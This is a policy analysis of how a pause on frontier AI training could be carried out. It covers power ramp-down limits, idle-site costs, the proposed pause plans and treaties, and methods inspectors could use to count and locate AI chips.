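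Ride-through rules would still let an operator switch a site off on purpose. A planned shutdown needs a separate limit on the ramp rate, which is how fast demand falls. PJM plans to develop such a limit in early 2027. Alberta's grid operator, AESO, already says in its June 2026 guide for data centers that it may limit a site to 10 megawatts per minute. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would take 100 minutes to shut down. A large American grid could probably allow a faster ramp, since Alberta's grid is much smaller than PJM's. AESO also asks each new site to submit its startup and shutdown sequence before it connects, which is close to what a pause plan would need.

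NERC already recommends some useful preparations. In its guideline, NERC asks data centers to give grid operators forecasts from five minutes to seven days ahead, including notice of large planned changes, and to name a contact who is available around the clock. In its May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), it told grid planners to collect each site's maximum ramp rate in both directions. Ignoring the alert carries no penalty, but a government preparing for a pause could start by finding out which of the largest sites have supplied this information.

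### Batteries, dummy work and on-site generation

A training run halts all at once, but the site can reduce its power draw gradually. The simplest way is to run dummy calculations on the chips when the real ones stop, then switch off the racks in small groups. At about 130 kilowatts per rack, operators can switch off roughly 75 racks a minute under a limit of 10 megawatts per minute.

Some of the tools for lowering power gradually already exist. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a "power burner" mode in Nvidia's firmware that manages the drop in power when a job ends. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) explores software that keeps power steadier during pretraining by filling gaps in the chips' work. Ramping down a one-gigawatt site over 100 minutes with dummy work would use about half a gigawatt on average, or some 830 megawatt-hours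 in total. The electricity would cost around $67,000 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Batteries can do the same job by charging while the grid supply falls. They would have to absorb almost a gigawatt at first, though the total energy is modest. The standard battery system in Newkirk and colleagues' model handles 60 megawatts and stores 240 megawatt-hours, so the site would need about 17, with a fifth of their storage capacity free. Smaller batteries in the racks help mainly with the first seconds. The prototype in *EasyRider* (2026) stretches a drop from milliseconds to 30 seconds or more, but for a one-gigawatt site, a 30-second ramp would still be 200 times as steep as Alberta's limit.

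Inference is a poor substitute for either. *Inference as Flexibility* (Liang, 2026) simulated a 150-megawatt site that divided its power among training, inference and a constant base load. When a training run started, the site could make room for it by serving customers more slowly. When the run stopped, inference could grow only a little before answers became too slow. The site broke the 10-megawatt limit for 33 seconds while power was falling, but adding a battery eliminated these violations.

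If a site runs on its own gas turbines with no grid connection, the operator has to reduce their output in step with the chips, because there are no other customers to absorb the surplus. Backup generators can keep a site running after its grid connection is cut, so an order to power down has to cover them as well. SlashGear's *Why Do Data Centers Use Diesel Generators?* explains that Microsoft's batteries need to last only about 30 seconds, until the diesel generators take over, and that data centers typically store fuel for 24 to 96 hours. One site in Virginia has 715 megawatts of generator capacity, about twice what it expects to draw from the grid. If a government cut only the grid connection, a site could still be training four days later, although operators may install less backup for training halls than for halls that serve customers.

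### What an idle gigawatt costs

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that one gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 to 60 billion to build, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia's chips and systems. A site built since then may well cost more. Taking the lower total, the daily cost has three main parts:

- Chips and systems: $35 billion over a useful life of five years is about $19 million a day.
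- Buildings, power and cooling equipment: $15 billion over 20 years is about $2 million a day.
- Cost of capital: at 7% a year, the rate Newkirk and colleagues use, $50 billion costs about $10 million a day at the start.

The total is roughly $31 million a day, whether or not the chips are working. A two-week stop of the whole site would cost about $430 million and a six-week stop about $1.3 billion. The daily total depends most on how long the chips stay useful, and rises to around $35 million if they last four years. The estimate leaves out anything the company loses by falling behind a competitor, which its managers may care about more.

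Switching everything off saves little money. A one-gigawatt site uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $1.9 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 6% of the daily cost of the idle site. Leaving the chips on but idle saves less, because cooling, storage and other equipment keep running. This base load is 35% of the site's power in Liang's model. So an owner has almost no financial reason to cut the power, and would do so mainly to reassure others or because the site was unsafe.

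Moving the chips to inference costs the owner much less, if there are enough customers, and safety research can use the time that the pause is meant to provide. But the company could resume training within an hour, which makes this kind of pause among the easiest to break. A mixed arrangement seems more practical for a pause of weeks. The company would seal the checkpoints, use most of the chips for inference, and switch off only the halls for which it has no permitted work.

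Fixed commitments add to the pressure to resume. Many AI companies rent much of their compute under long contracts and may have to pay for it even when it sits unused. Utilities charge large customers for reserved capacity as well as electricity used, so part of the power bill also continues. Chips ordered before the pause keep arriving, which adds to the idle capital. A company could reduce this pressure beforehand by negotiating the right to delay deliveries or sublet capacity during a pause. Suppliers would probably charge for such a clause, and it would be much harder to obtain once a pause had begun.

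## What plans exist for a pause ordered or agreed by governments?

Several detailed plans exist, but no government has adopted any of them. The mildest rely on guidelines or a voluntary charter, and the strictest is a treaty led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The plans are fairly precise about which training should stop and how inspectors would check that it has. They are much weaker on the legal power to order a pause and on who may end it.

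### Coordinated pausing, the 2023 scheme

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one company discovers a dangerous capability, its competitors should stop work too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
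3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test that started the pause.

Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, under a contract with each other, under a common auditor they hire, or under a law. The decision to resume would then rest with each company, the companies together, the auditor, or a regulator, respectively. Alaga and Schuett found the common auditor particularly promising and wanted pausing to become a legal duty eventually.

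OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 followed much of this sequence, except that no competitor stopped because of what OpenAI had found. Alaga and Schuett also left the scheme's hardest definitions open, setting no threshold for failing a test and no measure of how similar two models must be. Both definitions matter commercially, because a company that is behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold back its rivals.

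### A crisis plan for the White House

A plan published in September 2026 is meant for a situation in which a president suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and calls the heads of the AI companies to the White House. The plan is modeled on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which lasted thirteen days and in which about fifteen people made the main decisions. By comparison, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

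The plan begins with two to four weeks of urgent work. The president and his advisers would have to judge how dangerous it is to continue, how far behind China is, and whether China could be hiding large data centers. Meanwhile, the leading American companies would sign a "Pacing Charter" listing what they will not do and how they will check on each other. Signing would be voluntary, though the government could encourage it with rewards or the threat of penalties.

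An interim deal with China would then gain about three months. It might put strict requirements on data centers above a certain size, to delay any model capable of recursive self-improvement while letting less advanced training continue. Inspectors, satellites and spies would check compliance, because governments already trust these methods. During those months the US would spend heavily on better verification, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, its crash program for Covid-19 vaccines. A durable deal would follow, with more countries, probably a role for Congress, and verification closer to that of a treaty.

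The short timetable is realistic given how governments behave in a crisis. The plan is weakest in assuming that only a few data centers could run the dangerous training. If Samuel Hammond is right about the importance of older clusters, inspectors would have only weeks to arrange monitoring of many more sites.

### Required shares of compute

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in early August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, presents a plan for the United States alone with four options. The simplest is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally.

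The government could enforce a pause by requiring each company to use all of its compute to run inference for outside customers. Training, experiments and internal use of models all need compute, so a company with none left over could not train a better frontier model. Any chips that customers did not need would have to stand idle.

Some AI progress would continue during a pause. Engineers could find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies could stockpile training data before the pause took effect. A company might also let an outside firm use its models to generate training data, then buy that data. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

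The group sees the full halt as a stopgap. For the longer term, it suggests that companies use at least 70% of their chips to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. At those minimums, a company with a million chips would have 700,000 serving customers, 250,000 on safety and 50,000 left for building more capable models. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities about as much as another 50,000 chips used for building more capable models.

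Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, as the dispute over Anthropic's 14-day rule showed. The AI Futures Project would try to avoid this problem by requiring each company to publish the code and results of everything it ran on the safety share, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company could still use those chips to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The required share would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

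Instead of the 70% rule, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. That is much stricter than the 60 to 90 days Dario Amodei wants. The most ambitious option is to cap risk itself, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. In the group's worked example, the cap comes to roughly 1% a month, which the group calls enormously high. A government could abuse this system more easily, because an assessor's judgment is harder to check than a share of compute.

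The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether strict limits would do much good today.

### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

IFP prefers its narrower version of pacing to a general halt. Nobody has yet set the threshold at which companies would start moving chips and staff out of dangerous research. IFP would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, set it. After consulting companies and outside evaluators, CAISI would write guidelines on unacceptable levels of risk, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to reassign researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable.

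The guidelines would not be binding, so this proposal is easier to start than any of the others. IFP sees their main value in making officials and companies plan for the "day after" a sudden jump in capabilities. But if the jump came before CAISI had finished the guidelines, a president would have little to act on.

IFP also insists that no measure should systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries. A purely voluntary pause would disadvantage them because only they would stop.

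### The draft international agreement

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the US and China would lead. It measures training runs in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and sorts them into three bands:

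- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The weights of many such models are already public, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can try to stop large modifications.

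The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored facility. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Colossus 2 could in theory perform 10²⁴ operations in 15 minutes.

A fixed compute limit becomes looser over time because better methods get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the ceiling in December 2026 would produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3. The draft therefore also restricts AI research and allows only approved techniques for runs in the middle band.

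Scher and colleagues acknowledged in a 2026 conference version that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and some useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors.

Since governments are unlikely to accept all of this at once, Scher and colleagues describe six stages:

1. The US and China issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips.
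2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports every year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to solve the safety problems.
6. The world builds superintelligence using those solutions.

The incident hotline that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. The rest of that stage looks unlikely as long as President Trump rejects working with China on AI.

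### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on September 23, 2026 that would pause "advanced AI development". According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and review processes. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". In the press release, published by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans.

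The summary contains no threshold for "advanced" AI, and its definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

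An earlier Sanders bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would not directly restrict training at existing sites.

### The plans compared

| Plan | Trigger | Authority | What stops | Verification | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Companies, an auditor or a regulator | Work on that model and similar ones | Public pressure, an auditor or a regulator | Companies, the auditor or the regulator |
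| Crisis plan | A president's alarm | Mostly executive action, with a voluntary charter | Training that could lead to recursive self-improvement | Inspectors, satellites and intelligence | Undecided |
| AI Futures Project | AI close to automating all coding, or earlier | US government | All frontier improvement at first, most of it later | Auditors inside the companies | US government, by adjusting the shares |
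| IFP | A risk threshold, not yet set | Government incentives | The riskiest automated research | Legal threats at home, new tools abroad | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | The treaty takes effect | Treaty led by the US and China | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Chip tracking, on-site inspectors and intelligence | The US and China, by consensus |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The bill becomes law | Congress | "Advanced AI development" | A new federal department | The department, once its rules and reviews are in place |

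### If the order came on a Monday

If the US government decided to stop training at the country's largest sites, companies could halt their runs within minutes, so how the first day went would depend mainly on whether officials knew what to order. The 100% rule is probably the most usable instruction, because it is short and companies could start following it the same day.

Scher and colleagues would also send people to every site with more than 10,000 H100 equivalents on day one, to start monitoring and make sure nobody removes chips, but customers could keep using existing models. Alaga and Schuett would have the developer contain the model that caused the alarm, while competitors learned of the danger. Under the crisis plan, the president would still be questioning his advisers at that point, and training could continue for weeks.

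An order that names only the largest sites would start to lose effect during the first week, because a company could copy a checkpoint to a smaller cluster and continue training there. The 100% rule would prohibit this because it covers all of a company's compute, wherever it is. The rule would have to apply to whoever uses the chips, since a different company may own them, as at Colossus 1. Scher and colleagues address the problem by extending monitoring to every cluster above 1,000 H100 equivalents by day 10.

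Someone also has to confirm that the outside customers are real. The AI Futures Project would prefer auditors with nearly as much access as employees, but few companies could admit them within a week. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

After that the plans diverge. The crisis plan is meant to produce an interim deal with China by the end of the first month, which would last about three more months. The AI Futures Project would replace the full halt with the 70% and 25% shares once the auditors were ready. Scher and colleagues would still be extending monitoring, to cover every cluster above 100 H100 equivalents by day 100. Their treaty text gives countries 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities, which conflicts with the two years their accompanying timetable allows for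 the smallest.

None of the plans covers the engineering of the shutdown, including whether a company may save a checkpoint before it stops, who would hold the keys to the sealed copy, and how fast a site may cut its power. The speed of the power cut matters less under the 100% rule, because most of the chips stay on. But if the government feared a model that was already trained, switching every chip to inference could make matters worse. Alaga and Schuett's scheme addresses that case by having developers also restrict access to similar models already in use.

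### Legal authority, competition law and compensation

No plan names a statute that clearly lets a president order a private company to stop training. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing today with little setup, but it accepts that some of its proposals, including an agency with the power to compel audits, may need Congress to act. It mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, only as a possible way to control the supply of compute. The executive order Trump signed in June 2026 created only a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

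The other plans mostly work around the problem. The crisis plan relies on the voluntary charter, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules at home. Alaga and Schuett suggested that regulators could stretch existing powers, citing the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 investigation of OpenAI under consumer protection law. A company that wanted to resist could probably challenge any of these in court, but several of the largest developers might comply anyway, given what their leaders have said about pacing.

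A charter brings its own difficulty, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defense. Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, proposed several precautions:

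- Each company commits to pause on its own, without discussing the commitment with competitors.
- An auditor or regulator passes on news of a failed test, so that the companies do not have to talk to each other.
- Nobody shares commercially sensitive information, agrees on prices or output for profit, or punishes companies that stay out.

A binding government order would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same order have not agreed with each other to pause. A charter that competitors sign together at the White House is riskier, and its drafters would be wise to seek an antitrust exemption first. Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance.

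Compensation gets even less attention. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright or let owners keep them in monitored facilities in return for benefits such as cheaper electricity. Sanders and Casar list penalties but no compensation.

A three-month stop would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt site about $2.8 billion, at the $31 million a day estimated earlier for an idle site of that size. Letting companies sell inference is probably the cheapest way to compensate them, and it costs taxpayers nothing. But if every frontier company moved all its chips to inference in the same week, supply could exceed demand and lower prices, so the income might cover much less of the loss than a single company would expect.

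### Who decides when training resumes

Under the draft treaty, the limits stay in place unless the Executive Council agrees to relax them. The council would include the US and China and act only by consensus, so either country could block a relaxation indefinitely. Scher and colleagues also suggest demanding conditions for lifting the limits, including strong controls on misuse and a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable its large clusters.

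The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also favor continuing the pause, because the pause lasts until the new department has written its rules. A president or Congress that left the department short of staff would prolong the pause, perhaps unintentionally.

The crisis plan leaves open both the sign-off on resuming and what happens if the interim deal collapses. It does identify the danger that those who profit from resuming, or from never resuming, could take over the decision.

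The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the compute shares accordingly. If China came close to overtaking the US, the US could speed up again.

How long the US could pause alone depends on how far behind China is. Scher and colleagues put the gap at about six months in 2025. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, and the crisis plan assumes 10 to 14 months. The later estimates are longer partly because Chinese companies learn from American models, for example by training on their outputs, and would have no new ones to learn from during a pause. By any of these estimates, the US could stop alone for three months and still be ahead, but a full year would use up most or all of its lead.

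The legal version of coordinated pausing has the clearest procedure of the arrangements proposed so far. An auditor makes a recommendation and a regulator decides. Neither has a commercial stake in the next model, but the companies that do would put heavy pressure on both.

### Simple tools now or advanced verification first?

People who want a pause to be possible disagree about what to build first. Some want to develop advanced verification, such as devices or cryptographic proofs that show what a data center has been computing. Others want to prepare tools that officials could use next month, including inspection protocols, satellite and thermal monitoring, and records of chip sales.

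The case for simple tools is that officials with two weeks to decide in a crisis will not trust a technology they have never seen, and will turn to inspectors and intelligence agencies. The crisis plan estimates that fewer than 100 people work seriously on verifying frontier AI, and that the number could grow a hundredfold or more once a government commits itself. Work that can wait will therefore be much easier to staff later, but a briefing for the president or a protocol for the first inspection has to exist before the crisis.

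The case for advanced tools is that crude ones make a pause expensive. The AI Futures Project warns that in an unprepared international pause, each country might have to shut down most of its GPUs because the other side could not tell permitted work from forbidden training. With better tools, such as devices that monitor network traffic or changes that limit chips to inference, most GPUs could keep earning money. IFP's call for early prototypes is consistent with this argument.

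The AI Futures Project thinks auditors and government enforcement are enough for a pause within the US, so the two sides disagree mainly about a deal with China that has to last longer than a few months. For such a deal, waiting is probably riskier than the crisis plan assumes. A large increase in money and staff can speed up research and software, but it helps less with hardware that engineers have to manufacture, install in working data centers and let a suspicious rival take apart.

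Money is a poor reason to choose between simple tools and hardware with long lead times. IFP wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which is less than the cost of leaving one gigawatt site idle for three days. Experienced people are scarcer than money, so it makes sense to put most of them on the simple tools and the rest on the hardware. The draft treaty follows a similar order, starting with inspectors on site and later shifting some of their work to tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

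## Could inspectors find and count the chips?

Inspectors could begin counting declared chips within days of an agreement, using site visits, serial numbers and cameras. Hidden chips would be much harder to find. Outside analysts can find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents as long as nobody disguises them, but smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a forbidden training run would need.

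### Two tasks and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, breaks verification into parts that amount to two tasks. Inspectors have to account for what known data centers are doing and show that nobody has large hidden data centers or a large scattered collection of chips.

An agreement can fail if inspectors can't monitor the declared sites or can't find undeclared ones. Even perfect monitoring of every declared site would be worth little if the same country had 50,000 chips in an undeclared one. Counting the declared chips helps with both tasks, because inspectors need to know how many chips a site has to account for its work, and how many there should be to notice if any are missing. Checking what the chips compute is a separate technical problem.

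Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to give largely independent evidence:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but secure versions need more research and probably new chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new hardware |
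| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much computing a site does | Needs research, plus trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Available now, possibly without the other side's consent |

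If all six layers were complete, each could verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. This is still a goal, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research on them advances substantially.

Inspectors can install taps and sensors only in buildings they have found, so the search for hidden sites depends more on records and people. Satellite images can help, but Baker and colleagues class them as a less robust supplement.

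### Counting declared chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider physical inspection the only way governments could immediately start locating chips. Inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure no chips leave. The method needs no new technology, but the host country has to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings.

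Inspection is manageable even at the largest sites. Colossus 2 opened with about 550,000 chips in roughly 7,600 racks. If the owner had emptied 1% of the racks and removed about 5,500 chips, inspectors who opened 300 racks at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty. At ten minutes per rack, that takes 50 hours, or about a day for six teams. Smaller removals take longer to find. If the owner had emptied only 0.1% of the racks, the same sample would miss them about three times in four.

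An owner could fill a rack with older chips or empty casings, so inspectors should compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's shipping records. They should also read each sampled chip's identity both electronically and from its label, and run a short timed calculation to confirm its speed. Cameras then have to cover every exit, including the route used to send broken chips for repair. Otherwise, at a site that replaces thousands of chips a year, working chips could be taken out among the broken ones.

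Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but that Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and nobody has proved in court that the chips went to China. Still, the gap is larger than many training clusters, and the comparison did not show where the chips were. The first count in a pause should therefore come before owners have had time to move anything.

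### Sales and manufacturing records

Only a few factories can make frontier AI chips, and almost every chip leaves a trail of invoices, shipping papers and customs forms. Analysts can already use much of this material. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belong to owners in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

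Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, think further work could trace many of these and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a weak one, since Colossus 2 opened with fewer chips. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show which building it is in, so a state could cheat using chips whose owners are known.

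Scher and Thiergart nonetheless prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. The supply chain is narrow, whereas developers can increasingly train one model across many sites, none of which has to be conspicuous. An appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the treaty began.

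The experience with American export controls is discouraging. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two approaches:

- Diversion: analysts added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and for cases nobody had detected. They guessed that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light. This gave a median of 530,000.
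- Resale: they multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in China by the likely volume per seller, then allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Detection rates of 10% and 80% are both plausible, and they imply very different totals.

A treaty could work better than the export controls have. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so the United States has had no help from Chinese authorities. A treaty partner would at least be obliged to account for the chips, but inspectors would start without a reliable total to check that account against. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its title question as unanswered and tries to answer it by counting every chip that China could have obtained.

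Customs and banking data can help inspectors find undeclared chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centers need, and for large payments to chip suppliers. It cites the US government's Blue Lantern program, under which officials check arms exports before and after shipment. Smugglers can evade detection by using shell companies, and a state can do so by using older or domestically made chips.

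### Location checks built into chips

A chip could also report its own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which several servers in known places each message the chip and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so that no other device can answer in its place.

The timing sets a maximum distance because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower, which lowers the practical limit to around 1,000 kilometers. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. With servers in enough places, the verifier can confirm that a chip is still in Texas rather than Shenzhen.

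The method's main weakness is that someone could extract a chip's key, put it in a cheap computer in Texas, let that computer answer the messages, and ship the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart expect that the method needs chips with better protection against tampering, or a secure second processor beside each existing chip. Replacing or refitting millions of chips would take years. The method is also too coarse to show whether a chip is in its declared hall or in a warehouse across the road, though some governments might accept it because it reveals so little and needs no foreign visitors.

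For a pause in the near future, location checks would be most useful on new chips sold abroad. They would do little about a government that hides chips within its own borders.

### Satellite and heat images

Public searches for large data centers have improved quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered more than 500 systems but only an estimated 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's list had reached 44% by September 2026, though the two counts use different definitions. These researchers were looking for sites whose owners mostly announce them, apply for permits and welcome publicity.

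From above, the best clue is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how it changes with size:

| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What the site resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Little else of its size, since the computing fits in about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
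| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-meter shipping container |

In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out. In a test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, his automatic image analysis software found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size.

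The limit of 10,000 H100 equivalents rests on that one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find sites well below that size. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

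Infrared imaging could help inspectors find hidden chips, because a chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Wasil and colleagues call the method particularly promising for this reason, but they also list ways to defeat it, such as building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed data center with 100,000 H100 equivalents. It would give off 150 to 200 megawatts of heat. At a depth of 35 meters in open coastal water, currents would usually spread that heat so widely that the surface warmed by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Thermal satellites that can measure sea temperature also have coarse resolution and can't measure it through clouds.

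Underwater microphones would do slightly better. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away, so it would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would still need sonar images to know what they had found.

Building the site would be much harder to hide than running it. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it would need, and analysts can track them by satellite. Maintenance is an even bigger obstacle. Hardware failures interrupt large training runs every few hours, and many of them need a technician to unplug and clean a cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government that wanted to cheat would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

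The finding about timing also applies on land. Excavation, new power lines and deliveries of cooling equipment are easier to notice than a finished site, so monitoring that starts only when a pause begins would miss the best evidence. Governments can collect images of this activity now, without anyone's permission, and old images of a suspicious site would still be useful years later.

### Power data

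Data centers use a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use far less at night, so an analyst with utility records can pick out likely sites. With a threshold of 10 megawatts, the list is short enough to check by hand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers that large worldwide, which is probably an undercount. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of mid-size commercial customers have similar loads.

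Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so they are hard to tell from data centers by their electricity bills alone. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Refrigerated warehouses and some factories are hard to distinguish for the same reason.

Inspectors can use power data immediately where utilities cooperate. In a rival country, someone would have to steal the records or measure the grid covertly. A site powered by its own gas turbines doesn't appear in utility records, although its fuel deliveries and exhaust heat might reveal it. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could place chips inside a power plant, where a large load would look normal.

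Images and power records do not prove a violation, but they can help inspectors decide where to look. Wasil and colleagues compare this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. An unexplained 10-megawatt load, for example, would give inspectors a building to visit. The treaty would have to let them enter undeclared sites at short notice, because a week's warning might be enough time to remove the chips from a small one.

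### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A covert project with thousands of chips needs electricians, network engineers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Financial rewards can encourage them to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US program for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Their information led to a $415 million settlement in 2016.

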